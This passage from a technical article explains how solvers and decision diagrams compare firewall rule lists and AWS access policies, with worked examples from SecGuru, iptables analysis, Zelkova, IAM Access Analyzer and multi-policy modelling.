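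One counterexample is a TCP packet from 10.1.7.5, port 50000, to 10.2.0.8, port 22. List B denies it under r₁, but list A allows it under r₂, so guests can now try to log in to the servers.

An anomaly check would not reveal the change, because r₁ is correlated with r₂ and with r₃ in both lists, so the two reports would be the same. Random testing would almost certainly miss it too. The difference contains about a trillion packets (2⁴⁰), but that is only one in 2⁶⁴ of all possible packets.

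In a first-match list, moving an allow rule up never removes access, and moving a deny rule up never adds any. An edit that moves several rules can add access for some packets and remove it for others, which makes the old and new lists incomparable.

### Firewall decision diagrams

Before solvers became common in this field, Mohamed Gouda and Alex Liu developed a method that removes the dependence on rule order. *Diverse firewall design* (Liu and Gouda, 2004) adapts an idea from fault-tolerant software by having several teams design the same firewall independently and then examine every difference between their versions. The method finds these differences by converting each rule list into a firewall decision diagram.

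A firewall decision diagram is like a flowchart that asks about one field at a time. The branches leaving each point carry sets of values that do not overlap and together cover the whole field. Every packet therefore follows exactly one path, which ends in "allow" or "deny". The comparison has three steps:

1. Build a diagram from each list by adding its rules one at a time. Where a rule covers only part of a branch, split the branch in two. Packets that an earlier rule has already settled keep their result.
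2. Split branches further until both diagrams have the same branches everywhere.
3. Go through the two diagrams together and list the paths that end differently.

In the office example, a diagram that starts with the source address has three branches, for the guest Wi-Fi, the rest of the office and everyone else. The last two are the same for A and B. On the guest branch, B denies everything, while A allows TCP packets to the servers on port 22, which is the same difference that the formulas gave.

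The result is complete and easy to read, since every path is a block, but a diagram can become very large. If each of n rules has one range per field, the range endpoints divide each field into at most 2n + 1 pieces, so five fields produce at most (2n + 1)⁵ paths. For 1,000 rules, that bound is about 3 × 10¹⁶. Real lists stay far below it because they reuse many of the same ranges.

The difficulty of comparing two policies depends more on the number of fields than on the number of rules. Jayaraman and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard if the number of fields is unlimited, so no known method is fast in every case. When the number of fields is fixed, as in a packet filter, the bound above grows only as a power of the number of rules.

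### SecGuru

Microsoft's tool SecGuru uses the SMT solver Z3 for the search. It represents each field as a bit vector, a binary number of fixed length. In *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure* (2016), for example, Bjørner and Jayaraman translate the source range 10.0.0.0/8 into the condition that the top eight bits of the source address equal 10. SecGuru combines such conditions into a formula for the whole list and passes the two difference questions to Z3.

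A single counterexample does not show how large a difference is, so SecGuru extends it to a block of packets. In the office example, it could start with the packet from 10.1.7.5 and widen one field at a time, as long as every packet in the block is still a counterexample. The source grows to the whole guest network, the destination to all the servers and the source port to every port, while the destination port stays at 22. SecGuru then excludes this block and uses Z3 to look for another counterexample. There is none here, so one line describes the entire difference.

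Such a list can reveal arithmetic mistakes. In an example by Jayaraman and colleagues, an administrator narrows a deny rule for forged source addresses from 171.64.0.0/15 to 171.64.0.0/18 in order to admit two ranges that begin with 171.64. The original range also included the 65,536 addresses that begin with 171.65, which the new rule no longer blocks. The paper's description of the difference omits them. A full comparison would include them, unless a line omitted from the printed rule list blocks them.

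SecGuru can also check a list against "contracts", which describe traffic that the list must allow or must deny. One of Bjørner and Jayaraman's contracts sets an upper limit on what the list allows by barring customers' machines from the remote-login ports of management devices. Another sets a lower limit by requiring that those machines can reach DNS servers.

Microsoft has used SecGuru in Azure since 2013, according to *Validating datacenters at scale* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2019). Bjørner and Jayaraman report more than 40,000 checks a month, each taking 150 to 600 milliseconds. SecGuru checks the firewall rule lists whenever a router changes and once a day. While Microsoft was building new data centres, the tool raised about one alert a day, and each alert identified three to five faulty ranges of roughly 4,000 addresses.

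In their 2016 paper, Jayaraman and colleagues also measured running times on a dual-core computer with 4 GB of memory:

| Lists | Checking one contract | Listing all differences between two lists |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's own, 200–1,000 rules | 0.3 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Artificial, 1,000 rules | 0.3–0.8 seconds | About 80 seconds |
| Artificial, 15,000 rules | 2–38 seconds | About 33 minutes |

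The artificial pairs were a deliberate worst case, since the two lists in each pair had no traffic in common. An administrator normally compares two versions of the same list.

The best-known use of SecGuru was to shorten a list of more than 3,000 rules at the boundary between Microsoft's network and the internet. The list had grown over several years without a plan, and updates often caused outages. Engineers cut it to fewer than 1,000 rules without a major outage. They wrote contracts for the traffic they understood, checked them before each change, and allowed the handling of all other traffic to change. Passing those contracts does not prove that the shorter list allows only traffic that the longer one allowed, because each contract covers only the traffic it describes.

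The online marketplace eBay set a stricter goal for its border list. Its *Safe ACL Change through Model-based Analysis* explains that the rewritten list had to be functionally equivalent to the live one, and that reviewing changes of several hundred lines by eye was ineffective. Batfish's *Safely refactoring ACLs and firewall rules* shows administrators how to analyse the full effect of such a rewrite before deploying it.

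Firewall lists reveal a lot about a network, so their owners are reluctant to send them to an outside service. *Outsourcing SAT-based Verification Computations in Network Security* (2025) proposes sending a disguised formula instead. The owner combines two lists into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the lists differ, randomises it and sends only the randomised version. This tests equivalence, but a "sat" answer alone does not show which list allows more, so checking containment would require sending "A and not B" separately.

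### Conditions that a tool cannot model

Many firewalls check more than five fields. By early 2017, the Linux firewall iptables had more than 60 kinds of condition with over 200 options, according to *Verified iptables Firewall Analysis and Verification* (Diekmann, Hupel and colleagues, 2018). Every release adds more, so no analysis tool is likely to support them all.

Ignoring an unfamiliar condition can produce badly wrong results. Diekmann and colleagues ran ITVal, an analysis tool that groups addresses with the same access, on the firewall rules of a Synology storage device. The rules first limit the rate of certain packets, then admit packets from established connections, block some ports, admit everything else from the local network 192.168.0.0/16 and drop the rest. ITVal should have found two groups, the local network and everyone else, but it put every address into one. It gave the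 correct result after they removed the first two rules, including the one for rate limits.

Their own method adds a third truth value, "unknown". A rule with an unknown condition, such as a rate limit, can still definitely fail to match. For example, a rule that applies only to TCP packets does not match a UDP packet, regardless of the rate limit. If all the other conditions hold, the result is unknown. Negating an unknown condition leaves it unknown.

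Next, the analysis replaces each "unknown" with a definite value in one of two ways. "In doubt, allow" treats uncertain allow rules as matching and uncertain deny rules as not matching, so the resulting list allows at least everything the real one does. "In doubt, deny" does the opposite, so its list allows at most what the real one does. Diekmann and colleagues prove that both bounds hold however the unknown conditions behave.

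To prove safely that A is contained in B, a checker should enlarge A and shrink B:

| Uncertain rule | In A, the supposedly weaker policy | In B, the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Allow rule | Assume that it matches | Assume that it does not match |
| Deny rule | Assume that it does not match | Assume that it matches |

Let A⁺ be the enlarged version of A and B⁻ the shrunken version of B. If B⁻ contains A⁺, then A ⊆ A⁺ ⊆ B⁻ ⊆ B, so B contains A. Enlarging both policies, or shrinking both, would be unsound. For example, an enlarged B could include a packet that A allows but the real B denies, which would hide the violation.

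This approach is safe, but it causes false alarms. For the Synology device, Diekmann and colleagues set aside the rule for established connections and used a model that covered only addresses and protocols. The enlarged list allows everything from the local network, while the shrunken list allows nothing because a rate limit could apply to any packet. A checker using these two versions could not prove that the list is contained in itself.

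One remedy is to give a condition that appears in both lists a single true-or-false variable, so that the solver cannot make it true in one list and false in the other. This works only if the condition gives the same result in both. Diekmann and colleagues point out that a few iptables conditions change their internal state every time the firewall evaluates them, so even "a and not a" can be true.

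A person can also resolve the uncertainty by checking live traffic. When the team analysed its own laboratory's firewall of about 2,800 rules, the shrunken version again allowed nothing. They traced the result to the second rule, which they suspected could never apply. They changed the live rule to only log matching packets, saw no matches for months and concluded that they could delete it.

The team checked its proofs with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. This exposed an error in the procedure for removing unknown conditions. The procedure relied on an equation that holds for true and false but fails once there is a third value. Everyone had agreed that the procedure looked correct, and early experiments had not revealed the error.

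Isabelle could not detect a mistake in the model of iptables. An early version of the model treated a port as a number without a protocol. When the tool simplified an artificial list that made exceptions for TCP source port 22 and UDP destination port 80, it mixed up the two protocols. The proofs were valid for the model, but the model did not match how iptables behaves. The team later found real lists that triggered the error, although it had not affected their published results.

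The mistake was in handling negation. "Not UDP port 80" covers every packet that isn't UDP, as well as UDP packets to other ports. Diekmann and colleagues warn that any tool that reduces conditions to a flat bit vector either makes this mistake or cannot support complicated negations. Their warning seems too broad, since a formula that negates "the protocol is UDP and the port is 80" as a whole handles the case correctly.

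### What a five-field comparison misses

Two lists can agree on all 2¹⁰⁴ combinations of the five IPv4 fields and still grant different access, for example if they treat IPv6 traffic differently. IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, has 128-bit addresses, which raises the total for the five fields to 296 bits. A solver needs only wider variables, but the checker also has to read the IPv6 rules, which Linux administrators traditionally keep in a separate list. ITVal supports only IPv4, so it would miss a server whose IPv4 list is strict and whose IPv6 list allows everything.

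Outbound traffic often has its own list. With iptables, one list applies to packets addressed to the machine, another to packets it sends and a third to packets it forwards. The Synology rules described above apply to incoming traffic, so comparing two such lists cannot show whether an intruder who controls the device could send its files to an outside server.

Connection state is harder to leave out, because most traffic depends on it. In Diekmann and colleagues' laboratory, more than 95% of about 15 billion packets matched the rule for established and related connections. They also analysed a home router with about 500 rules. They expected it to block packets from private address ranges, but it let them through if their connection was in a certain state. The administrator confirmed the fault and later rewrote the whole firewall.

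The state of a connection can be treated as one more field in the formula. Diekmann and colleagues prove that looking up the state beforehand and attaching it to the packet as a label is equivalent to looking it up while the firewall reads its rules. In *Consistency verification of stateful firewalls is not harder than the stateless case*, Buttyán, Pék and Thong show that checking stateful firewalls for inconsistent rules also reduces to the stateless problem.

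Some routers approximate connection state by checking TCP flags in the packet header. Jayaraman and colleagues compare a list that admits TCP packets from only one address range with a version that also admits "established" traffic from anywhere. The added rule admits any TCP packet with the ACK or RST flag, whether or not a connection exists. SecGuru includes the flags in its comparison and lists six combinations that only the second version allows. A five-field comparison would have to ignore the added rule and call the lists equivalent, or ignore the flags and report that the second version admits all TCP traffic.

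Rate limits cannot be treated as another field in the same way, because they concern traces. The Synology list allows an average of one ping per second, after an initial burst of five. Raising the limit to 1,000 per second would not change which combinations of the five fields can get through, but it would let an attacker send far more pings.

Every comparison of lists also relies on the firewall following its list correctly. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) addresses this separate problem of enforcement by replacing handwritten code with a verified program. The method covers rules that compare roles, permission flags and exact resource names at fixed positions in a request. In a test deployment on the verified operating system seL4, it covered the complete access-control list of OPNsense 19.1.7, an open-source firewall, and made each decision within microseconds.

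## Zelkova: comparing single AWS policies

A rule in Amazon Web Services (AWS) can depend on user names, file names, source networks and the time since someone signed in, while a basic packet filter checks a few numbers. A tool that compares AWS rules therefore has to reason about text as well as numbers. AWS built Zelkova to do this. It translates two access policies into formulas and compares them with SMT solvers, as Backes and colleagues described in 2018.

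### The AWS policy language

An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement has an effect, either allow or deny, and names the principals, actions and resources it applies to. The names of actions and resources may contain the wildcards `*`, which stands for any number of characters, and `?`, which stands for exactly one. AWS allows a request only if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does, regardless of the order of the statements.

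A statement may also have conditions, each with an operator, a key and one or more values. For example, the operator StringEquals with the key aws:sourceVpc and the value vpc-111bbb222 limits a statement to requests from one virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside AWS. Some keys, such as the sender's IP address, work across services, while others belong to one service. The key s3:prefix, for example, belongs to the storage service S3 and describes the folder someone wants to list.

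According to AWS's *Conditions with multiple context keys or values*, all of a statement's conditions must hold, but one matching value per key is enough. With a negated operator, the value in the request must match none of the listed values. So in an allow statement, adding a value to a StringEquals condition can only add access, while adding one to a StringNotEquals condition can only remove it. In a deny statement, both effects reverse.

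### Two earlier tools

Researchers had compared policies automatically before Zelkova, mostly in the standard policy language XACML. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, which turns each policy into a decision diagram, much like those for firewalls, that branches on yes-or-no questions such as "is the role Faculty?". Margrave then combines the diagrams of two versions into one that shows the old and new decision for every combination of answers. In one example, a careless edit gives teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight newly allowed combinations, four of which involve final grades, which assistants should not have access to. A reader can spot the mistake in this list without writing a formal requirement. For a real conference-management system with 50 such questions,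 the comparison took two milliseconds. But Margrave did not support complex conditions or different types of data.

*Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver* (Hughes and Bultan, 2008) covered more of XACML. It defined partial orders between policies and translated each comparison into a formula with only true-or-false variables. In its example, one policy bars minors and people who have already voted from voting, and another lets people see the results. The combined policy allows a 17-year-old who has already voted to vote again if the same request also asks to see the results. True-or-false variables can represent only a limited number of ages or names, so the method can miss an error that occurs only with a value outside the chosen range. Backes and colleagues therefore call it unsound. SMT solvers can reason about numbers and strings directly, without this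 limit.

### From statements to a formula

Zelkova's formula has variables p, a and r for the principal, action and resource of a request. Each condition key k has two variables, one for its value and a Boolean, existsₖ, for whether the request includes the key at all. Backes and colleagues build the formula in three layers:

- **Policy:** (S₁ ∨ S₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …), where the S's are the allow statements and the D's are the deny statements.
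- **Statement:** p is one of the listed principals ∧ a is one of the listed actions ∧ r is one of the listed resources ∧ every condition holds.
- **Condition:** existsₖ ∧ (op(k, v₁) ∨ op(k, v₂) ∨ …), where op is the operator and the v's are the listed values.

The last formula works for ordinary operators but not for negated ones. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, a negated condition is true when the key is missing, but existsₖ would make it false. The "or" would also be wrong, because no string equals two different values, so "k is not v₁ or k is not v₂" is true of every string. A correct translation is ¬existsₖ ∨ (k ≠ v₁ ∧ k ≠ v₂ ∧ …). The paper uses a simplified version of the language, so the tool presumably treats negated operators separately.

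The operators and wildcards become constraints of several kinds:

| In the policy | In the formula |
|---|---|
| `cs2*/Exam*` | Begins with "cs2" and contains "/Exam" |
| `*240/*Exam` | Contains "240/" and ends with "Exam" |
| `ab*bc` | Begins with "ab", ends with "bc" and is not "abc" |
| `cs???/Exam*` | Matches the regular expression `cs.../Exam.*` |
| "Uploads" in any mix of capitals | Matches `[uU][pP][lL][oO][aA][dD][sS]` |
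| 11.22.33.0/24 | (address & 0xFFFFFF00) = 0x0B162100 |

Zelkova expresses patterns with at most two `*` wildcards as prefix, suffix and "contains" constraints. The third row needs an exception because "abc" begins with "ab" and ends with "bc" but is too short to match the pattern. Patterns with more wildcards need a regular expression, a more general notation for sets of strings. For example, `a*b*c*d` requires a "b" before a "c". The simpler constraints (begins with "a", contains "b", contains "c", ends with "d") would also accept "acbd".

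As with unknown firewall conditions, a formula that accepts too many strings may cause a false alarm if it is used for policy A, but it can hide a violation if it is used for the reference policy B.

Zelkova normally handles case-insensitive operators by converting the values they compare to lower case. If another condition on the same key is case-sensitive, that conversion would interfere with it, so Zelkova instead uses a regular expression like the one in the table.

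For addresses, & is a bitwise "and", which here sets the last eight bits to zero before the comparison. A solver can then prove that every address in 11.22.33.0/24 also lies in 11.22.0.0/16. Numbers are simpler because the language can compare them but has no arithmetic. For example, a policy cannot add up the sizes of several downloads.

### Students and teaching assistants

Backes and colleagues illustrate the comparison with two policies for a university course. The action getObject reads a file.

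| Statement | Effect | Principal | Action | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ | Allow | students | getObject | cs240/Exam.pdf |
| X₁ | Allow | tas | getObject | cs240/Exam.pdf, cs240/Answer.pdf |
| Y₀ | Allow | Anyone | getObject | `cs240/*` |
| Y₁ | Deny | students | getObject | cs240/Answer.pdf |

Policy X is X₀ ∨ X₁, and policy Y is Y₀ ∧ ¬Y₁. To find out whether Y contains X, the solver looks for a request that satisfies "X and not Y". Such a request must either fail to match Y₀ or match Y₁:

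- It cannot fail to match Y₀. X allows only reads of two files, both of which are in the folder cs240.
- It cannot match Y₁ either. That would require a student reading the answers, but X₀ allows students only the exam, and X₁ applies only to teaching assistants.

The formula "X and not Y" is unsatisfiable, so Y allows every request that X allows. "Y and not X" is satisfiable because, for example, Y allows a student to read cs240/ClassRoster.pdf and X does not. X therefore allows strictly less than Y.

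Y has a more serious fault. Its deny statement covers only students, so anyone else in the world can read the whole folder, including the answers.

The proof that Y contains X depends on each request having exactly one principal. In Margrave's model, a request can carry several roles at once, so someone who is both a student and a teaching assistant would be a counterexample. X₁ allows that person to read the answers, but Y₁ denies it.

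### Writing a requirement as a policy

Zelkova has no separate language for requirements. A user writes an upper limit as another AWS policy and checks whether it contains the policy in question. Suppose the university wants people to read course files only from its own network, vpc-111bbb222. Backes and colleagues write this as a reference policy with two allow statements:

1. Anyone may use getObject on any resource if the request comes from vpc-111bbb222.
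2. Anyone may use putObject, listBucket and all other actions on any resource, from anywhere.

The second statement does no harm because this policy serves only as a limit and never grants anyone access. It ensures that any counterexample is a read from outside the network. Without it, a policy that let a lecturer upload a file would violate the requirement, which concerns only reading. Both X and Y violate the limit because neither has a condition on the network, so a teaching assistant could read the exam from home. Adding the condition to X₀ and X₁ would fix X.

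AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* recommends another form of reference policy, which allows actions and resources broadly and then denies the problematic ones. Its example denies iam:PassRole, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service, for a group of sensitive roles. If the reference policy B allows everything except a set of requests D, "A and not B" simplifies to "A and D", so the solver only has to determine whether A allows any request in D.

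The two forms differ when AWS introduces a new action. If the reference policy lists the permitted actions, any policy that grants the new one fails the check until someone updates the reference policy. If the reference policy allows everything and then denies D, the new action passes unless D already covers it. Listing the permitted actions is safer, but it causes more alarms.

Zelkova also has built-in checks for common requirements, so users don't have to write their own. The S3 console uses one of these checks to label a storage bucket "Public" or "Not public".

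### A missing key opens a queue

The message queue described earlier accepted messages from anyone because of a single operator. Both versions of its policy allow anyone to send a message, under one condition on the key aws:sourceArn, which identifies where the message comes from:

- Version 1 uses ArnEquals with the value mytopic.
- Version 2 uses ForAllValues:ArnEquals with the same value.

The prefix ForAllValues is for keys that can have several values in one request. AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* gives the example of a user who deletes several tags from a virtual machine at once. With ForAllValues, the condition is true only if every tag in the request is on the policy's list. It is also true if the request has no tags, because then there is no tag that isn't on the list.

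The same logic applies to the queue. Let e mean that the request has a source, and let s be the source:

- Version 1 = e ∧ (s = mytopic)
- Version 2 = ¬e ∨ (s = mytopic)

"Version 1 and not version 2" is unsatisfiable because it would require the source to be both mytopic and something else. "Version 2 and not version 1" simplifies to ¬e, so version 1 allows strictly less than version 2, and the requests it excludes are exactly those with no source.

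A checker without the variable e would miss this. It would translate both conditions as s = mytopic and report that the policies are equivalent. It is easy to forget to model whether the source is present, because neither policy mentions it.

Other operators also treat missing keys differently:

| Operator | Result when the key is missing |
|---|---|
| StringEquals, ArnEquals, IpAddress | False |
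| StringNotEquals, StringNotLike | True |
| StringEqualsIfExists | True |
| ForAllValues:StringEquals | True |
| ForAnyValue:StringEquals | False |
| Null with the value "false" (the key must be present) | False |

A request without the key can gain access if the condition evaluates to true in an allow statement, which then applies, or to false in a deny statement, which then does not. AWS therefore advises adding a Null condition to allow statements with ForAllValues and to deny statements with ForAnyValue. It also advises against using either prefix with keys that have at most one value.

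A policy with a stricter numeric limit can still be incomparable to the original if some requests lack the condition key. AWS describes a condition requiring the user to have signed in with multi-factor authentication within the last 3,600 seconds. Requests made with a user's long-term access keys do not include the time since sign-in, so they fail the condition. Suppose someone shortens the limit to 1,800 seconds and also changes the operator to its IfExists version. The new policy denies a request made 40 minutes after sign-in, which the old one allowed, but it also allows requests made with long-term access keys, which involve no such sign-in.

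### Speed, scale and "unknown"

The wildcards make the comparison PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only as a power of the input's size. No known method is fast in every case, but most real policies are far from the worst case. In 2018, Backes and colleagues timed Zelkova on one million randomly selected questions, and it answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and build the formulas.

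Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. In 2018 these were Z3, CVC4 and Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that AWS wrote for regular expressions. Backes and colleagues counted how often each was fastest on two million checks:

| Result | Z3 | CVC4 | Z3Automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsat (one million checks) | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |
| Sat (one million checks) | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |

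They explain the zero by noting that, in their experience, simple string constraints were always enough to make a formula unsatisfiable, and the two general solvers find such conflicts quickly. To show that a formula is satisfiable, a solver must satisfy every constraint, including the complicated ones. Z3Automata was often fastest in cases where the other two never finished.

Both general solvers failed, for example, to determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No string does, because the first `*` in the second pattern can also match the extra "b". Z3Automata is designed for such questions. It converts each pattern into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time and accepts or rejects it.

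When comparing two policies, Zelkova returned "less permissive", "more permissive", "equivalent" or "incomparable". It returned "unknown" if it met something it did not support or if the solvers ran out of time. It did not return a counterexample, although the solver's values contain one, and Backes and colleagues listed adding this feature as future work. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) applies the same two-way check in a tool called PolicySummarizer, which uses the solver's values to describe how two policies differ.

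If a solver times out and returns "unknown", a bucket's intended users can lose access even though nobody has changed the policy. S3 can block public access to a bucket automatically, and for safety it treats a timeout as if the bucket were public. AWS therefore has to make sure that a new solver version does not time out on questions an older one could answer.

When Backes and colleagues wrote about Zelkova, services made between a few million and tens of millions of calls to it a day. In 2026, Torlak put the figure at a billion a day. Torlak also described Zelkova's encoding as "sound but not complete", so some of its alarms may be false.

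A counterexample may be a request that never occurs in practice, as with the invented action s3:FooBar. For example, the key s3:prefix applies to listing folders, so a request to read a single file has no reason to include it. Suppose A allows all reads, while B allows all reads except those that include s3:prefix. The policies are equivalent in practice, but a formula that lets any key accompany any action would yield a read with s3:prefix as a counterexample.

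### CheckNoNewAccess

AWS customers can compare policies through IAM Access Analyzer, a service built on Zelkova. Its CheckNoNewAccess call takes an existing policy, a new policy and a policy type. The type is either identity, for policies that grant permissions to a user or role, or resource, for policies that grant permissions on something like a storage bucket. To check a policy against an upper limit, the user submits the limit as the existing policy and the policy being checked as the new one.

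In AWS's example, the existing policy lets users start and stop only the virtual machines whose "Owner" tag matches their user name. The new policy leaves out this condition, and the check returns FAIL.

According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, PASS means that the new policy allows no new access, while FAIL means that it "might" allow some. PASS is therefore a claim of containment, but FAIL does not prove that a violation exists. The call compares the policies in only one direction, so finding out whether a change removed access requires a second call with the policies swapped:

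| New policy checked against old | Old policy checked against new | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| PASS | PASS | The policies are equivalent |
| PASS | FAIL | The old policy contains the new one, which may be strictly weaker |
| FAIL | PASS | The new policy contains the old one and may allow more |
| FAIL | FAIL | The policies may be incomparable |

Two calls can prove that two policies are equivalent, but not that one allows strictly less than the other. Proving that requires a real request that only one of the policies allows. A FAIL comes with a description and can identify the statement responsible, which the web console highlights. AWS does not return a request, so the user has to work one out and test it against both policies.

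The call compares one document with another, so it does not cover the combined effect of several policies. AWS charges for each check, according to its *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. The call can return an error instead of a result, for instance when the service is overloaded or cannot process a policy. An automated system should therefore require a PASS before allowing a change, because a system that blocks only on FAIL would let the change through after an error.

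### The AWS Support policy of December 2021

This check can catch the kind of mistake that AWS once made. AWS's automated support systems work in customers' accounts under a policy called AWSSupportServiceRolePolicy. AWS (2021) acknowledged that the policy "inadvertently included" s3:GetObject, the permission to read stored files, from 23:48 UTC on 21 December until 08:23 UTC the next day, when AWS reversed the change. Spectral's *Ensure 'AWSSupportServiceRolePolicy' policy does not use 'v20' policy version* identifies the faulty version as number 20 and confirms that the permission was new.

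These records are enough to predict the main result. If the previous version allowed no reads of stored files, comparing version 20 with it would return FAIL because of s3:GetObject. Predicting everything the check would flag would require earlier records, but AWS's table of changes to the policy starts only on 17 February 2022.

Simply comparing this policy with its previous version would not have helped much, however, because AWS often adds permissions to it. AWS lists 145 new permissions in an update of 8 December 2025 and another 105 on 29 January 2026. Every such update would fail the check, and reviewers would soon come to expect failures. A better reference policy would allow everything except reading customers' data. Version 20 would then fail, while updates that add only other permissions would pass.

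AWS also stated that nobody could have used the permission, because only certain support systems can assume the role and they have no function for reading stored files. Comparing the two policies would show only that the new one no longer prevented such reads. It cannot confirm or refute AWS's statement, which depends on the software that uses the role.

### Whether the guarantees are necessary

Kaushik (2022) argued in *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk for the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik, who had helped build a simplified version of Zelkova based on the 2018 paper, still encouraged organisations to adopt such tools.

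Most of the examples above support the objection, at least as far as the solver is concerned. A much simpler program could use the earlier rule-by-rule test, which looks for a single rule of B to cover each rule of A, and also make sure that no deny statement of B overlaps A's allow statements. This is sound if the program rejects anything it does not understand. It gives the right result in these cases:

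- **Students and teaching assistants:** Y₀ covers both X₀ and X₁, and Y₁ overlaps neither, so the program proves that Y contains X.
- **Virtual machines:** the new statement lacks a condition that the old one has, so the old one does not cover it.
- **The message queue:** the program rejects version 2 as long as it requires identical conditions or knows how ForAllValues treats a missing key.
- **AWS Support:** no statement in the old version covers s3:GetObject, assuming that the permission was new.

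The program fails on the university's network requirement. Suppose a single statement lets staff both read and upload files from vpc-111bbb222. The reference policy allows reads in one statement and uploads in another, so neither alone covers the staff statement, and the program raises a false alarm. A solver easily proves containment. The program could split statements by action, but it would then need a complete list of actions to handle a wildcard such as `s3:*`, and each such improvement would make it more like a solver.

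The simple program is useful in these examples because it also guarantees that any change it approves adds no access. AWS provides a free list of known mistakes, with security warnings and suggestions. The list can catch many errors but offers no such guarantee, since a policy that triggers no warning may still allow more than the one it replaces.

Kaushik's other criticism, that Zelkova's comparisons make broad requirements difficult to write, is harder to answer. A check can only find violations of the requirement it is given. In AWS's own demonstration, a developer adds permission to pass a sensitive role, together with `dynamodb:Delete*`, which includes deleting whole database tables. The reference policy denies only the passing of sensitive roles, so the comparison reports that permission but not the deletions. AWS catches them with a second check, `CheckAccessNotGranted`, but only because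 someone had put `dynamodb:DeleteTable` on a list of critical actions.

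## AWS policies in combination, and the size of a difference

Zelkova can show which of two AWS policies allows more, but AWS usually consults several policies before it allows a request. Someone's effective access, meaning the requests that actually succeed, depends on all of them together. AWS lists nine types of policy, of which six matter most here:

| Policy | What it applies to | Can it grant access? |
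|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A user, group or role | Yes |
| Resource policy | A storage bucket, queue or other resource | Yes |
| Permissions boundary | A user or role | No, it only restricts |
| Session policy | One temporary session | No, it only restricts |
| Service control policy | Users and roles across an organization's accounts | No, it only restricts |
| Resource control policy | Resources across an organization's accounts | No, it only restricts |

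Within one account, an allow from either the identity policy or the resource policy is usually enough, so the two combine as a union. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that boundaries and organization-wide limits instead form an intersection with the identity policy. An explicit deny in any of these policies overrides every allow.

A policy that can only restrict access may not restrict every request. A macaroon's caveat applies to every request made with the token, but a permissions boundary does not limit what a resource policy grants to a user by name. Session policies have a similar exception. Suppose a session policy allows only reading, while the policy of a bucket in the same account allows deletion. According to AWS (2025), the session policy blocks the deletion if the bucket policy names the role behind the session, but not if the bucket policy names the session itself.

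### A role in one account, a bucket in another

AWS built a tool called IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer to analyse policies in combination. Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show why it is needed with a role named Ace in account 111. Ace wants to read a file from the bucket Photo, which belongs to account 222. They consider three cases:

- **Case A:** The bucket policy allows account 111 to read, but Ace has no identity policy. AWS denies the request, because nobody in account 111 has passed the permission on to Ace.
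- **Case B:** Ace's identity policy allows the read, but the bucket has no policy. AWS denies the request, because account 222 has not agreed to it.
- **Case C:** Ace's identity policy allows the read and the bucket policy allows account 111 to read. AWS allows the request.

One might hope to get these results by running Zelkova on each policy separately and joining the answers. But the bucket policy in cases A and C names only account 111, so Zelkova finds that it does not allow a request from Ace:

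| Case | Does the identity policy allow Ace? | Does the bucket policy allow Ace? | Joined with "and" | Joined with "or" | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| B | Yes | No | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| C | Yes | No | Deny | Allow | Allow |

Combining the two answers with "and" gives the wrong result in case C, and combining them with "or" gives the wrong result in case B. No other way of combining them works, because the two cases have the same answers but different outcomes.

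What separates them is whether the bucket policy allows account 111. IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer therefore evaluates the bucket policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with the account. Let I stand for the identity policy and R for the bucket policy:

allowed = I(Ace) ∧ (R(Ace) ∨ R(111))

R(111) is true in case C and false in case B, so the formula gives the right result in both. It is also right in case A, where I(Ace) is false. The second alternative, R(111), represents delegation. Account 222 trusts account 111, and account 111's administrator decides which of its users and roles receive the access. Some principals, such as a temporary session under a role, have longer chains of delegation, which the tool also models.

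All three evaluations concern the same action and the same file. If each evaluation had its own variables, a solver could satisfy the formula with one file that the identity policy allows and another that the bucket policy allows.

The formula above leaves out explicit denials. Each evaluation can result in an allow, an explicit deny, or neither, which AWS calls an implicit deny. The request fails if any of the three evaluations gives an explicit deny. Within a single account too, if a bucket policy allows Ace's request but Ace's identity policy explicitly denies it, AWS denies the request, although joining the two results with "or" would allow it.

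### Testing the model

The model is useful only if it matches the engine that makes AWS's access decisions. Barnett and colleagues wrote it in a small language designed so that each line of the model corresponds to a line of the engine's code. They generated about 1,500 tests, each with a set of policies and a request, and ran them through the model, the engine, and a program they had written from AWS's public documentation.

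The model and the engine gave the same result on every test. The program based on the documentation missed two edge cases, and AWS has since changed the documentation. One of the cases involved NotPrincipal, which applies a statement to everyone except the principals it lists. AWS now warns customers not to use it in a deny statement for users or roles that have a permissions boundary.

The tests cover every combination of policy types and of the three outcomes for each policy, but not the many ways to write a policy that produces a given outcome. The team relied on Zelkova for that. The agreement is strong evidence that the model combines policies correctly, but it isn't a proof, and any error in how Zelkova handles a single policy would carry over to the model.

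One of Amazon's security tools already combined identity policies and service control policies with its own code. On 3,819 of the tool's requests, the new model gave the same results and took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The agreement is unsurprising because these two policy types combine by intersection and need no delegation. The tool's owners switched to the new model anyway, because the tests against the engine gave them confidence in it and its speed was similar. The switch also let them include resource policies in their analysis.

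### A narrower document can leave access unchanged

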